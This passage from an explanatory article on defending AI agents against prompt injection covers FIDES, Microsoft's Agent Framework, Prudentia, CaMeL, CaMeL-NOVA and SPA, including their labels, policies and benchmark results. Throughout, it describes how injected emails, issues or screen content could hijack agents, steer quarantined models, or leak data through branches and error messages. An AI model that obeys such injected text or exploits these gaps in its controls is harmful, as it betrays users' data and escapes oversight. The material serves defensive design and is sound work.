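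Labeling too little data as untrusted is harder to notice, because everything appears to work. In a banking task, the user asked the agent to change the account password if there was a suspicious transaction. The amounts and dates were labeled trusted, and the descriptions were hidden in variables. The planner saw a large amount, judged it suspicious and changed the password without inspecting any description. The context was still trusted, so the controller allowed the change, and Costa and colleagues confirm that this broke no policy. But anyone who can pay money into an account chooses the amount, and so could trigger a password change even though a number can't hold an instruction. A developer who asks only whether a field could hold an injection will miss this, so it helps to ask who could have chosen the value as well.

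### Microsoft's implementation

In May 2026 Microsoft released a version of FIDES as part of its Agent Framework, a software kit for building agents. Microsoft's documentation says the component is experimental and available only in Python, with a .NET version "coming soon". This version has two integrity labels, as in the research system, but replaces sets of readers with three levels of confidentiality: public, private and "user identity", which covers personal data and credentials. Levels are easier to assign, but they don't specify which colleagues may read the data. If Priya's and Marco's emails are both private, a tool that accepts private data could send the sales figures to either of them.

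A tool's developer can prevent the tool from running in an untrusted context and set the highest level of confidentiality it accepts. Both checks apply to the context as a whole, and the documented options include no separate requirement for a recipient. In the documentation's example, an agent sorts GitHub issues, and an attacker's issue instructs it to read a file of secrets and post the contents as a comment. If the planner follows the instruction, the controller allows the read, which makes the context private. The agent then can't post the comment, because the commenting tool accepts only public contexts. An instruction to overwrite a file also fails, because the file-writing tool can't run in an untrusted context.

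The main settings and their defaults are as follows.

| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `auto_hide_untrusted` | on | Replaces untrusted results with variable names |
| `default_integrity` | untrusted | Applies to tool results without a label |
| `default_confidentiality` | public | Applies to tool results without a label |
| `enable_policy_enforcement` | on | Checks tool calls against the policies |
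| `approval_on_violation` | off | Asks the user about a forbidden call instead of blocking it |
| `quarantine_chat_client` | none | Supplies the quarantined model |

Turning off `auto_hide_untrusted` produces a shared history with label checks, much like Basic-IFC. The planner then reads the attacker's text, and only the checks on tool calls can stop an attack. Microsoft recommends this setting for easier debugging and when it doesn't matter what the planner reads as long as it can't act on it. When hiding is on, the developer also has to supply a quarantined model. Without one, the tool for questioning hidden data returns only placeholder text.

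Microsoft's launch post, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), warns that a tool the developer forgets to label counts as trusted and public. The current documentation gives a safer default for such a tool, untrusted and public. But it also states that a tool without labels takes the combined label of its inputs, and that a content item without a label counts as trusted. It doesn't explain how these rules interact. A developer should therefore label every source explicitly, or add an unlabeled test tool and check what label its output receives in the installed version.

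The default labels, untrusted and public, are secure only for integrity, although Microsoft calls them "secure-by-default". If a developer forgets to label a tool that reads salary records, the controller treats the salaries as public, and the confidentiality check lets the agent post them anywhere. Setting `default_confidentiality` to private is safer for an agent that handles private data, though it will block some harmless messages.

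A developer can turn enforcement off while labels keep accumulating, then check the log to see how many calls a configuration would block before turning enforcement back on. The research system's test results don't carry over directly to this component, which uses coarser confidentiality labels and different policies. Label tracking in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, is at an even earlier stage. It is off unless the user sets an experimental flag, and Microsoft has written policies for only some of GitHub's own tools and none for other providers' tools.

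## Letting the planner use what is hidden

With labels, the controller can show the planner an email's date while keeping the subject and body in variables. That is enough for some tasks, but others cannot continue until the planner gets some information about the hidden text. Most ways of providing that information weaken the protection.

### Tasks that depend on the data

Costa and colleagues describe a task by the user's request, the available tools and the set *D* of states in which the agent might find the data, such as every possible mailbox. For a particular state *d*, let *S*(*d*) be the set of all sequences of tool calls, each ending in a reply to the user, that complete the task. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence belongs to *S*(*d*) for every *d* in *D*:

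⋂ *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅

A task is data-dependent if no single sequence of calls works for every state. This definition is useful here only if the calls contain variable names. If they contained the values, even forwarding an email would be data-dependent, because the forwarded text differs between mailboxes.

Three of their examples start with the agent reading the top three emails. Forwarding the emails to a colleague or sending the colleague a summary is data-independent, because the same calls work whatever the emails contain. Creating a calendar event only if an email contains a meeting request is data-dependent.

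A planner that is given only `#read_emails_0` has the same input whether or not the mailbox contains a meeting request, so it creates an event with the same probability *q* in both cases. It acts correctly with probability *q* when there is a request and 1 − *q* when there isn't. At least one of these is 50% or less, however capable the language model is.

Costa and colleagues sorted the 97 user tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark by hand. They split the data-independent tasks by whether the quarantined model has to read something.

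| Share of tasks in each environment | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-independent, passing variables is enough | 47.5% | 0% | 18.7% | 19.0% |
| Data-independent, needs the quarantined model | 47.5% | 90.0% | 37.5% | 38.1% |
| Data-dependent | 5.0% | 10.0% | 43.8% | 42.9% |

The mix of tasks depends on what the agent is for. On the simulated Reddit and GitLab sites in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, the user tasks were commenting on a post and upvoting one, so none were data-dependent. A developer can sort a sample of real requests in the same way before deciding how much the planner needs to see.

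Data-dependent tasks also differ in how much of the hidden data the planner needs. Some depend on a single fact, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. In others, the data contains the instructions. Many of the banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which a yes/no answer cannot convey to the planner.

### Five ways to use hidden text

The options below run from the least exposure to the most.

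| Option | What the planner learns | What it can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the variable on unread | That a value exists and which tool returned it | Any action, if the tool accepts an untrusted value in that argument |
| Have the quarantined model write into another variable | That the model has produced an output | The same |
| Reveal a yes/no answer or a choice from a fixed list | One of the permitted answers | Consequential actions, if the policy accepts answers of that type |
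| Ask a person to endorse the data | The full text | Any action that the policy allows in a trusted context |
| Inspect the full text without endorsement | The full text, including any injection | Only what the policy allows in an untrusted context, unless a person approves more |

The planner needs only a variable's name to forward its contents. Costa and colleagues check each solution against a strict rule under which a tool call is safe if the model generated it from trusted inputs. A planner that forwards `#read_emails_0` without reading its contents follows this rule.

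To summarize the emails, the planner could reveal them with a tool called `inspect` and write the summary itself, but it would then call the sending tool from a tainted context. FIDES instead provides the quarantined model as a tool, `query_llm`. As in Willison's example, the planner calls it to summarize the stored emails and gets back a variable, `#query_llm_0`, which it sends to Priya. The emails never enter the planner's context, so its calls satisfy the rule. The summary is still untrusted, and text in an email could cause the quarantined model to leave it empty.

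The planner can fill several arguments in the same way. To call a reporting tool that takes a title and a date, it queries the quarantined model once for the title and once for the date, then passes both variables to the tool. FIDES's system message forbids requesting both in one query, because the planner would get back a single variable and could not separate the title from the date.

### The meeting task, call by call

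Putting the quarantined model's answer in a variable does not help with the meeting task, since the planner has no access to that answer either. FIDES therefore lets the planner query the model for a restricted answer and reveal only that answer. Suppose one of the emails proposes a meeting on Friday at 3pm with Alice and Charlie.

| Call | What the controller or quarantined model does | What the planner sees |
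|---|---|---|
| `read_emails(number=3)` | The controller stores the emails | `#read_emails_0` |
| `query_llm(prompt="check for meeting", input=#read_emails_0, output="bool")` | The quarantined model reads the emails and answers "true" | `#query_llm_0` |
| `inspect(#query_llm_0)` | The controller reveals the answer | true |
| `query_llm(prompt="extract event details", input=#read_emails_0, output="dict(event_details)")` | The quarantined model extracts the day, time and participants | `#query_llm_1` |
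| `set_event(#query_llm_1)` | The controller fills in the details and creates the event | That the call has returned |

If the third call reveals "false", the planner stops there. In neither case does it see the day, the time or the names.

The last call still technically breaks the rule, because the history now contains one untrusted value. Costa and colleagues consider a Boolean (a true-or-false value) unlikely to cause an injection on its own, and suggest a looser policy that allows the event. The planner could also have the quarantined model choose from a list of tasks, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding the email.

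In the earlier hotel trace, the user wants a room from 11 to 15 January 2025 if the hotel's rating is above 4. The planner queries the quarantined model three times, reveals only the last answer, "true", and makes the reservation. The summary of the reviews stays in a variable, even when the planner refers to it in the reply. This is safer than the meeting task because the user supplies the hotel and dates, so the reviews can affect only whether the agent books. In the meeting task, the email's author also supplies the event's details.

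### How the software enforces the format

A prompt that asks for "true" or "false" does not guarantee either word, especially if the model has just read an injection. Constrained decoding provides the guarantee. At each step, a language model assigns every token a probability *p*(*t*), and the decoding software normally picks a token from that distribution. With constrained decoding, the software first works out the set *A* of tokens that could lead to a valid answer. It gives all other tokens a probability of zero and rescales the rest:

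*p*′(*t*) = *p*(*t*) / Σ *p*(*u*) for *t* in *A*, where the sum runs over all *u* in *A*

Suppose an injection has made the model 90% likely to begin its answer with "Ignore", leaving 6% for "true", 2% for "false" and 2% for everything else. If the software allows only "true" and "false", their probabilities become 75% and 25%, and the model has to stop after outputting one of them. The injection can still influence which of the two the model outputs, but it can't make the model output anything else. For a record such as the event details, the software can enforce the field names and the date format, but a free-text title could still contain any sentence.

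The list of valid answers also has to come from a trusted source. If the planner used variable names to pass the emails' hidden subject lines as the valid answers, revealing the chosen subject would show the planner text that a sender wrote.

Alternatively, the model can answer freely while ordinary code rejects anything except the two words. This blocks injected text equally well, but if the planner can see rejections, it can react to three possible outcomes instead of two.

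### Recording the answer's type

The controller's policy has to distinguish a revealed "true" from a revealed paragraph, and an integrity label cannot do this because both are untrusted. FIDES therefore adds the answer's type to its label. It ranks types by how much information they can carry:

bool ⊑ enum["a", "b", "c"] ⊑ string

Here "enum" means a choice from a fixed list, and ⊑ means "is no more restrictive than". A yes/no answer from untrusted, public data gets the label ((untrusted, public), bool), while a free-text answer from the same data gets ((untrusted, public), string). A policy for `set_event` can accept a context with the bool label and refuse one with the string label. When the controller joins two labels, it combines their security labels and types separately.

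The type also keeps the rest of the mailbox hidden. FIDES hides a tool result only if showing it would raise the history's label. Without types, the revealed "true" would make the whole history untrusted, so later emails would not raise the label and the controller would show them in full. When the label includes a type, a new email body would still raise it from bool to string, so the controller stores the body in a variable.

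Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of the planner they tested because most AgentDojo tasks did not need it, so their results provide little evidence of how well restricted answers work in practice. The tested planner told the quarantined model which type of answer to give, but nothing enforced that type, so a hijacked model could have returned a sentence instead. Microsoft's post on information-flow control still lists constrained decoding as a future direction. Anyone building an agent that relies on restricted answers would need to confirm that the software enforces the restriction.

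### How much an answer can carry

A yes/no answer carries at most 1 bit of information, and less when the answer is predictable. For example, if one mailbox in ten contains a meeting request, an answer that no attacker has influenced carries 0.47 bits on average. But an attacker may be able to choose the answer, so a designer should assume the full bit.

A choice among *k* options carries at most log₂ *k* bits, which is about 1.6 bits for a list of three tasks and about 9 bits for a list of 500 contacts. Free text of 100 characters can carry about 657 bits if each character can be any of 95.

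The capacities of separate answers add up. Twenty yes/no answers carry up to 20 bits, which gives

2²⁰ = 1,048,576

possible combinations. Each combination is a different input to the planner, and so may lead to different tool calls. One yes/no answer allows two possible inputs, and twenty allow more than a million. An attacker who controls the emails may be able to choose which of these inputs the planner receives, but cannot create a new one.

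It is hard to put an instruction in a short answer because the planner decides what each answer means when it writes the question, before any hidden text can influence it. A "true" in reply to "Does an email ask for a meeting?" cannot mean "forward the mailbox to this address". Twenty such answers could in principle spell any of the 456,976 combinations of four letters, but the planner would have to ask about individual letters.

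Even short answers can do harm when the planner relies on many of them. Suppose the planner asks the quarantined model whether each of 20 emails is spam, passes it the whole mailbox each time, and deletes every email that gets a "yes". One hostile email could then influence all 20 answers and determine which other emails the agent deletes. If the planner passes only the email it is asking about, each email can influence only the answer about itself.

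FIDES's type label does not detect this, because joining bool with bool gives bool. The label is the same after twenty revealed answers as after one, so a policy that checks only the label will accept both. A developer who wants to limit the total has to count the answers separately.

An answer limited to a few bits can still be false. The quarantined model may misread an email, or an injection may control its answer, and the planner then acts on a false answer in the correct format. Before letting a one-bit answer decide an action, a developer should consider what happens if the answer is wrong. An unwanted calendar event is easy to delete, but a payment may be impossible to recover.

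### Endorsing the data or approving each action

If the data contains the instructions, the planner has to read the text. Prudentia, the agent that *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* builds on FIDES, allows this in two ways. The planner can ask the user to endorse a variable, which means certifying its contents as trusted. If the user does, the controller relabels the data and reveals it, and the context remains trusted. The planner can also reveal the data without endorsement, but the context then becomes untrusted, and the user has to approve every later call that requires a trusted context.

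The example in the 2026 paper is a harmless email, labeled untrusted, that contains a to-do list of ten items, each requiring a consequential action. With endorsement, the user answers one question instead of approving ten separate calls, and the agent does the rest.

Under Prudentia's system message, each endorsement or approval counts as one intervention, and the planner should use as few as possible. The planner should ask for endorsement if more than one protected call will follow, and otherwise reveal the data without asking.

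When only one call may follow, it is usually better not to ask the user to endorse the data first, because the call may turn out to be unnecessary. In the meeting task, for example, endorsing the emails always takes one intervention, while the event needs approval only if an email asks for a meeting. If that happens in 30% of mailboxes, approving the event takes an average of 0.3 interventions. The user also judges a specific event instead of three whole emails.

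Counting interventions this way treats two different decisions as equal. A user approving a payment sees one action and its details, while a user endorsing an email has to read all of it and judge whether anything in it could misdirect the agent. If an attacker has added an eleventh item to the to-do list and the user misses it, the agent carries it out without asking again. Ten separate approvals give the user ten chances to notice something wrong, though the user may stop reading the requests before the last one. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* leaves the design of the approval and endorsement screens to future work, but suggests showing users the data's labels and where it came from.

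Endorsement may also permit more than the user expects. Prudentia does not let the user similarly declare private data safe to share, because whether sharing is safe depends heavily on the situation and is better decided by approving individual calls. But its policy for tools that send messages, like the one in the FIDES tests, allows any message from a trusted context, so after an endorsement the agent can send private data to a new recipient without asking the user.

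### Inspecting the text in a tainted context

The planner can inspect hidden text without endorsement and without interrupting the user if no protected action follows. In one published trace, the user asks Prudentia to summarize the day's appointments and find a link for resetting a password. The planner notes that it will need no protected tools, reveals the appointment descriptions and later an email, and answers without interrupting the user. An injection in that text could still change the answer, including the link, because these policies treat replies to the user as harmless.

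The order of the calls matters too. Prudentia's system message tells the planner to make any protected calls it can before revealing data without endorsement. If the user asks the agent to send Priya a known report and explain a new email, the agent should send the report first. If it opens the email first, it may need approval to send the report, even though the two tasks are unrelated.

When the planner inspects one variable without endorsement, Prudentia reveals every variable in its memory. The context is already untrusted by then, so hiding the other variables would not reduce the number of approvals, but it would keep more attackers' text away from the planner. A developer who also cares about that could reveal only the requested variable.

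Prudentia also forbids its planner from revealing the quarantined model's outputs and directs it to the original data instead. The planner therefore has to see the emails to complete the meeting task, whereas FIDES would reveal only one Boolean. This rule makes sense if any revealed answer taints the context as much as the full text does, but it loses the benefit of restricted answers.

In Microsoft's Agent Framework, the planner can inspect a hidden value with the `inspect_variable` tool. The documentation says that the framework logs the tool's use. The documented settings let a user approve a forbidden call but not mark data as trusted.

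### Making the planner justify an inspection

FIDES does not tell its planner what the policies are, so the planner may reveal a variable unnecessarily and then find that the controller refuses its next call. Prudentia adds each tool's policy to the tool's description and keeps the planner informed of the context's label. It also requires the planner to call a planning tool before every inspection and explain:

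- why it needs to see the data, and what it expects to find
- why it can't pass the variable on or use the quarantined model
- which protected calls will follow, and whether endorsement or approval would take fewer interventions

The planning tool does not check the explanation. In the published trace it replies, "Thank you for describing the plan. Noted." The requirement encourages the model to consider alternatives but cannot prevent a bad decision. The controller still checks the labels whatever the planner writes, so an injection that influences the explanation cannot stop the controller from asking the user.

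An attacker may still be able to influence when the planner inspects something. If the quarantined model cannot answer a question, it returns a fixed sentence asking for more information. Prudentia shows this sentence to the planner because its wording never changes, and the system message then suggests supplying more data or revealing the original variable. An email that gets the quarantined model to return the sentence could therefore push the planner towards reading that email. The sentence also appears sporadically when nobody is attacking, so seeing it alone would not alert anyone. To prevent this, a developer could have the controller stop the task after such a failure, but this would abandon some tasks that an inspection would have completed.

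## Planning everything in advance or one step at a time

FIDES and Prudentia query the planner again after every tool call, so both need rules about what the planner may see before its next decision. CaMeL, the Google DeepMind system that built on Willison's proposal, has its planner write a program for the whole task before any tool runs. The planner therefore can't read any tool results, but it has to anticipate whatever might happen during the run.

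### The same task planned both ways

CaMeL also fixes a flaw in the original proposal. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at a meeting. The document's name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address, and an injection in them can make it return the attacker's address instead. The attacker then gets the document even though the planner makes the right calls in the right order.

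Suppose the user adds that if Bob didn't ask for a document, the agent should ask whether he needs one. With simplified function names, a planner like CaMeL's might write this program:

```
notes   = read_file("meeting notes")
address = ask_quarantined("Find Bob's email address", notes, type=email)
asked   = ask_quarantined("Did Bob ask for a document?", notes, type=bool)
if asked:
    name = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes, type=text)
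    file = fetch_document(name)
    send_email(to=address, body="Here is the document.", attachment=file)
else:
    send_email(to=address, body="Do you need any documents?")
```

The language is a restricted form of Python, which models already write well. CaMeL's controller is an interpreter that runs the program one operation at a time. It attaches tags called capabilities to every value, which record where the value came from and who may read it. The tags on `address` record that it came from the notes. Before sending either email, the interpreter applies the sending tool's policy, which can allow addresses the user already trusts and require the user's approval for any others.

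FIDES would handle the same request as a sequence of turns. If Bob did ask for a document, the turns might look like this:

| Turn | Planner's call | What the planner sees next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read_file("meeting notes")` | `#read_file_0` |
| 2 | `query_llm("Find Bob's email address", #read_file_0)` | `#query_llm_0` |
| 3 | `query_llm("Did Bob ask for a document?", #read_file_0, output="bool")` | `#query_llm_1` |
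| 4 | `inspect(#query_llm_1)` | true |
| 5 | `query_llm("Which document did Bob ask for?", #read_file_0)` | `#query_llm_2` |
| 6 | `fetch_document(#query_llm_2)` | `#fetch_document_0` |
| 7 | `send_email(to=#query_llm_0, body="Here is the document.", attachment=#fetch_document_0)` | That the call has returned, if the user approves the untrusted address |

The CaMeL program takes one query to the planner, while the FIDES turns take eight, counting the final answer. The FIDES planner writes only the email that is needed, but the answer "true" has to enter its context so that it can choose the right one. CaMeL's planner writes both emails, and its context never includes which one was sent.

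People and software can also check a finished program before it runs. *CaMeLoT* passes the program to a model checker, which tests every possible path through it against rules such as requiring confirmation before any high-impact action. FIDES's controller can check a call only when the planner proposes it, after earlier calls have taken effect.

Willison also points out a privacy benefit. CaMeL's planner receives only the user's request, so a company could use a powerful hosted model as the planner and run a smaller quarantined model on the user's device. The planner's provider would never receive the tool results. FIDES, as Costa and colleagues tested it, offers less of this privacy because its planner sees trusted confidential data.

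### A fixed program that can take different paths

According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, CaMeL's plan cannot depend on tool results obtained during the run. But *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, allows untrusted data to determine which branch of the plan runs. These statements are compatible if "plan" means the program's text in the first paper and the path taken through the program in the second.

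The planner writes the program without seeing the data, so the program's text doesn't depend on the data. The tool calls that result can still depend on it. For example, the program might fetch a document only if the notes show that Bob asked for one. Untrusted notes can therefore affect which of the program's paths runs, but they can't add a new path.

With *S*(*d*) again the set of call sequences that complete the task, a program with conditions needs to satisfy only a weaker requirement than data independence:

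*run*(*p*, *d*) ∈ *S*(*d*) for every *d* in *D*

CaMeL can therefore complete some data-dependent tasks if the planner can list the cases in advance. A plan with three yes/no conditions in sequence can take up to eight paths, and a loop over a mailbox can act on any number of emails.

Such a program can't carry out instructions that the planner didn't anticipate, like an arbitrary to-do list in an email. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) use "data-dependent" only for tasks like this, where the data specifies the actions. Costa and colleagues would also apply the term to the Bob task. The claim that CaMeL can't handle data-dependent tasks therefore means different things under the two definitions.

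Hidden text cannot steer the planner, as argued earlier, but it can still affect which tool calls CaMeL makes. A variable-passing planner without inspection outputs the calls themselves, so their order can't depend on the emails. CaMeL's planner outputs a program, and the same program can make different calls for different mailboxes.

A branch can also reveal information, as the earlier meeting-room booking did. If Bob receives the email in the `else` branch, he can infer that the quarantined model found no request in the notes. *PolicySniff* (2026) describes a strict mode in CaMeL's interpreter that tracks these dependencies. In this mode, anything that runs inside either branch counts as depending on the notes, even if it contains no text from them.

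### When a call fails or an item is missing

Planning one call at a time should make it easier to recover from unexpected results, because the planner can change the plan after each call. But it can respond only to what the controller puts in its context.

| Problem | Program written in advance | One call per turn |
|---|---|---|
| A tool call fails | The program follows a fallback path if it has one, and otherwise stops | The planner can try another tool, if it learns that the call failed |
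| A value has the wrong format | The interpreter can reject the value or take a path written for that case | The planner can ask the quarantined model to convert it, if it learns of the problem |
| An expected item is missing | The program notices only if it contains a test for the item | The planner can ask a yes/no question about the item, reveal the answer and choose again |

The program above doesn't handle the case in which Bob asked for a document that no longer exists. The planner could have added a test after `fetch_document` and an email to send if the document is missing. Such a fallback is safe for the planner because only the interpreter receives the result of the failed fetch.

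The alternative is to query the planner again with feedback. The safest feedback comes from checks that finish before the program reads any data. These checks can report a syntax error, a tool that doesn't exist or a path that breaks a policy, and none of this can contain text from an email. When CaMeLoT rejects a program, it reports to the planner which rule the program broke, on which path, and roughly where.

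After the program has read data, even a failure notice with no details can carry information, as in CaMeL's retry loop. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), CaMeL's developers demonstrated a leak through exceptions that an attacker triggers. The strict mode is meant to address this leak too.

A developer who accepts some leakage could limit the feedback to a line number and a reason from a fixed list. A program with 20 lines and four possible reasons allows 80 different messages, so each attempt would leak at most about 6.3 bits, and three attempts at most 19 bits.

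The line number also helps prevent duplicate actions. If a program sends an email and then fails, a replacement that starts from the beginning may send it again. The controller could record completed calls and block repeats unless the user approves them.

The same choice arises at every turn in FIDES, because its planner can respond to a failed call only if the controller reveals the failure. However, Costa and colleagues' algorithm ends the run when the planner proposes a call that violates the policy, so the planner cannot try a different one.

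### Computer-use agents

Computer-use agents operate ordinary programs through screenshots, mouse clicks and keystrokes. Planning in advance is hard for them because they normally look at the screen before each action. A call such as `send_email` has a clear meaning on its own, but `click(x, y)` could log in, delete a file or close a window, depending on what is at that position.

Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to this setting. Their system, CaMeL-NOVA, withholds every screenshot from the planner and uses a quarantined model to read the screen while the program runs. NOVA stands for "Navigating via Observation, Verification, and Action", the order in which the planner is instructed to build each part of the program.

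1. **Observe.** The program asks the quarantined model to describe the screen, or fetches a list of the buttons and text on the page.
2. **Verify.** The program compares the description with a condition that the planner predicted, such as "a cookie notice is visible". A language model makes the comparison under a fixed prompt and returns OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN, and the interpreter selects the matching branch.
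3. **Act.** The program asks for the coordinates of a button or text box and then clicks or types. It checks afterwards whether the screen changed, and if it didn't, the program can try again in another way.

The planner's instructions also include general advice from the developers on how to dismiss cookie notices, tell whether a browser is already open, and explore a website before leaving it. This advice doesn't weaken the protection, because it comes from the developers.

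One published program, written by GPT-5, shows how quickly plans grow. The task is to browse a natural products database. The computer already has drugs.com open, but the planner doesn't have that information. The program first requests a description of the screen and tests whether it shows a website, the desktop or an empty browser page, with a separate path for each. It checks for a cookie notice at three points, each time trying four descriptions of the accept button. It also names three databases to look for in the search results. But the database the user wanted is on drugs.com itself, several links down in a list of drug categories, which the request doesn't specify.

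The table compares average plan sizes with those for AgentDojo, where the tools return structured data and the planner can list most cases in advance. The generic prompt lacks the NOVA instructions and the verification function.

| Average per program | AgentDojo | Computer use, generic prompt | Computer use, NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 52 | 72 | 213 |
| Tool calls | 5 | 20 | 41 |
| Branches | 4 | 11 | 40 |

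Roughly half of the tool calls in a NOVA program belong to fallback paths that a given run never uses. About 24 of its 40 branches depend on the quarantined model's output about the screen. An attacker who controls part of the screen can therefore influence which branch runs, and *Secure-CUA* (2026) shows that the attacker can also influence where a click lands, all without changing the program's text. Foerster and colleagues also left out the original systems' data policies, because writing a policy for `click` would require knowing what the click does.

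They also built a version of FIDES for the same tasks. With all results hidden, the planner could only write a fixed sequence of actions, which rarely works on a real screen. They therefore let it see yes/no answers about the screen, and limited each run to 15 mouse or keyboard actions, 70 calls in total and five uses of any one variable. These limits also cap how much the planner can learn. This version used far more tokens than CaMeL-NOVA because the controller has to send the planner the growing history at every turn.

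### Results on OSWorld

OSWorld is a benchmark of 369 tasks in applications such as Chrome, LibreOffice and the Thunderbird mail program. Scripts check the outcome of 339 of them, and the other 30 count as successes by default.

Foerster and colleagues first ran three agents without protection on the 339 tasks, allowing 15 steps for each task. The small open model UI-TARS-1.5-7B solved 60, OpenCUA-32B solved 76 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109. They then used each model as CaMeL's quarantined model and tested mainly the tasks that an unprotected agent had solved.

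| Model reading the screen | Tasks tested | Solved in 1 attempt | Within 3 | Within 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS, generic prompt | 60 that UI-TARS had solved | 6.7% | 18.3% | not tested |
| UI-TARS | the same 60 | 41.7% | 58.3% | 65.0% |
| OpenCUA | the same 60 | 36.7% | 58.3% | 66.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | the same 60 | 38.3% | 55.0% | 68.3% |
| OpenCUA | 76 that OpenCUA had solved | 28.9% | 48.7% | 63.2% |
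| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 that Claude had solved | 28.4% | 52.3% | 56.9% |
| UI-TARS | all 339 with a check | 15.0% | 22.7% | not tested |

The NOVA instructions raised the number of tasks UI-TARS completed within three attempts from 11 to 35 out of 60. The choice of model for reading the screen made little difference on those tasks.

The headline claim is that the protected agent retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. This figure comes from the second-to-last row, where the protected agent solved, within five attempts, 62 of the 109 tasks that Claude had solved in one. When it also had only one attempt, it solved 31, or 28%. The unprotected agent was also limited to 15 steps. It scored 37.7% on the full benchmark, including the 30 default successes, compared with a published 58.1% with 50 steps.

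The selection of tasks also puts the protected agent at a disadvantage. The unprotected agent had probably solved some of the 109 by luck and might have failed them on a second run. The test left out tasks that Claude had failed, so the protected agent had no chance to solve them.

The five-attempt figure is pass@5, where pass@*k* is the share of tasks for which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. It assumes that someone can always pick out the successful attempt. OSWorld's scripts can do this after the fact, but an ordinary user has no script to do it. Failed attempts also have no consequences in the benchmark, whereas a failed attempt on a real computer may already have sent a message or changed a file.

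If every task had the same chance *p* of success and the attempts were independent, pass@*k* would be

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If every attempt at every task had an independent *p* = 0.284 chance of success, five attempts would solve 81% of the tasks. Claude solved only 57%, because it solves some tasks easily and fails others almost every time. With 20 attempts, it solved about 73%. CaMeL's planner writes each program without receiving the results of the others, so a developer could generate several in parallel, but Foerster and colleagues did not test a way of choosing between them.

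Their other headline figure, an improvement of up to 19% for small open models, also depends on the number of attempts. On all 369 tasks, protected UI-TARS scored 29.0% within three attempts and unprotected UI-TARS scored 24.4% in one, a difference of 4.6 percentage points, or 19% in relative terms. In a single attempt, the protected agent solved 51 tasks. Adding the 30 default successes brings its score to 22.0%, slightly lower than without protection.

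The model that writes the program seems to matter most. Nine planners, all released in 2025, attempted 17 of the tasks that UI-TARS had solved. Within five attempts, GPT-5 completed 12 and Grok-4 completed ten, while the other seven each completed six or fewer. Weaker planners often left out fallback branches or had no good strategy for navigating an application. Some also wrote nearly the same program each time, so extra attempts rarely helped. Foerster and colleagues expect better reasoning models to improve these results. That is plausible, but 17 tasks are too few to rank the planners reliably.

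Choosing one action at a time brought no clear advantage. The FIDES version solved 20 of the 60 UI-TARS tasks in one attempt and 40 within five, compared with 25 and 39 for CaMeL-NOVA. This may be because yes/no answers give the planner too little information about a screen to adapt its actions.

### Requests that build on earlier ones

On Monday a user may ask an agent to find an invoice, and on Tuesday to pay it. If the agent shows the planner the stored invoice on Tuesday, any injection in the invoice enters the planner's context. If it shows the planner nothing, the planner has no record that the invoice is available. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) presents an agent that gives the planner a description of each stored result but not its contents.

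| What SPA stores | Example for the invoice | Where SPA uses it |
|---|---|---|
| The value | The amount and the account number | In tools and the quarantined model, while a plan runs |
| The label | Untrusted, private | In the check before a plan runs |
| The description | "Payment details from the Acme invoice", the names and types of the fields, and the request that produced them | In the planner's input |

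The planner writes the description as part of Monday's plan, before any tool has read the invoice, so the attacker can't write any of it. But this also means the description may not match what the tool returned. If the file turned out to be a reminder or an old invoice, Tuesday's planner would still see "Payment details from the Acme invoice". To catch the mismatch, its plan would have to include a step in which the quarantined model checks what the tool returned.

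A variable-passing planner like FIDES could handle the second request by continuing the same history. The earlier calls, with variable names in place of values, would show roughly what each variable holds. SPA's descriptions provide this information without the planner having to work through every earlier call.

For each request, SPA's planner writes one complete plan from six kinds of step: retrieving a stored value, calling a tool, querying the quarantined model, displaying something to the user, choosing a branch, and looping over a list. Conditions can only compare two values or test whether one exists, and tool arguments can't contain calculations. These restrictions let ordinary software trace the source of every argument before the plan runs. Each step inside a branch takes on the label of the branch's condition, much as in CaMeL's strict mode.

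If the plan fails this check, SPA ends the request without telling the planner why. It does the same if a tool fails or returns a value in the wrong format. Girrens and Wang want to prevent a planner from getting an unsafe plan accepted by revising it repeatedly. SPA is stricter here than CaMeLoT, which tells the planner why it rejected a program. CaMeLoT's reasons contain no text from emails or files, so how much this difference matters depends on how likely the policies are to have gaps that a planner could find through repeated attempts.

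Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, on AgentDojo's 97 tasks and on a version that splits each task into two to five requests. When an earlier request had stored the result that a later one needed, the later plan retrieved it in 95.4% of cases without label checks and 89.9% with them. Including cases where nothing had been stored, the rates were 80.1% without label checks and 73.4% with them.

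Without label checks or attacks, hiding the stored values from the planner lowered completion of the split tasks only slightly, from 65.9% to 62.5%. The difference varied widely between environments. When the planner could see the values, completion rose from 56% to 81% in banking but fell from 70% to 50% in travel, which had only 20 tasks.

The label checks reduced completion much more, from 62.5% to 35.3% on the split tasks and from 53.0% to 29.0% on the original ones. SPA sets one trust requirement for all of a tool's arguments, so an untrusted message body can block an email even if the recipient is trusted. FIDES can set a separate requirement for each argument. SPA also doesn't let the user endorse a value. If the payment tool requires trusted input, SPA would refuse to pay even a genuine invoice on Tuesday, because the account number came from an untrusted file. Most of the loss therefore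 comes from these rules and not from planning in advance. Girrens and Wang suggest finer labels, separate requirements for arguments and limited endorsement as remedies.

The tests provide less evidence about attacks that wait for a later request. Known injections succeeded in 0.3% of runs on the split tasks without label checks and in 0.2% with them. The 0.2% is two runs, and SPA had rejected the plan in both, so the benchmark seems to have counted them by mistake. But even when the planner could read the stored values, only 0.6% of attacks succeeded. Girrens and Wang attribute this low rate to the attacks, which weren't designed to wait in storage and take effect later.

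## What an attacker can still do

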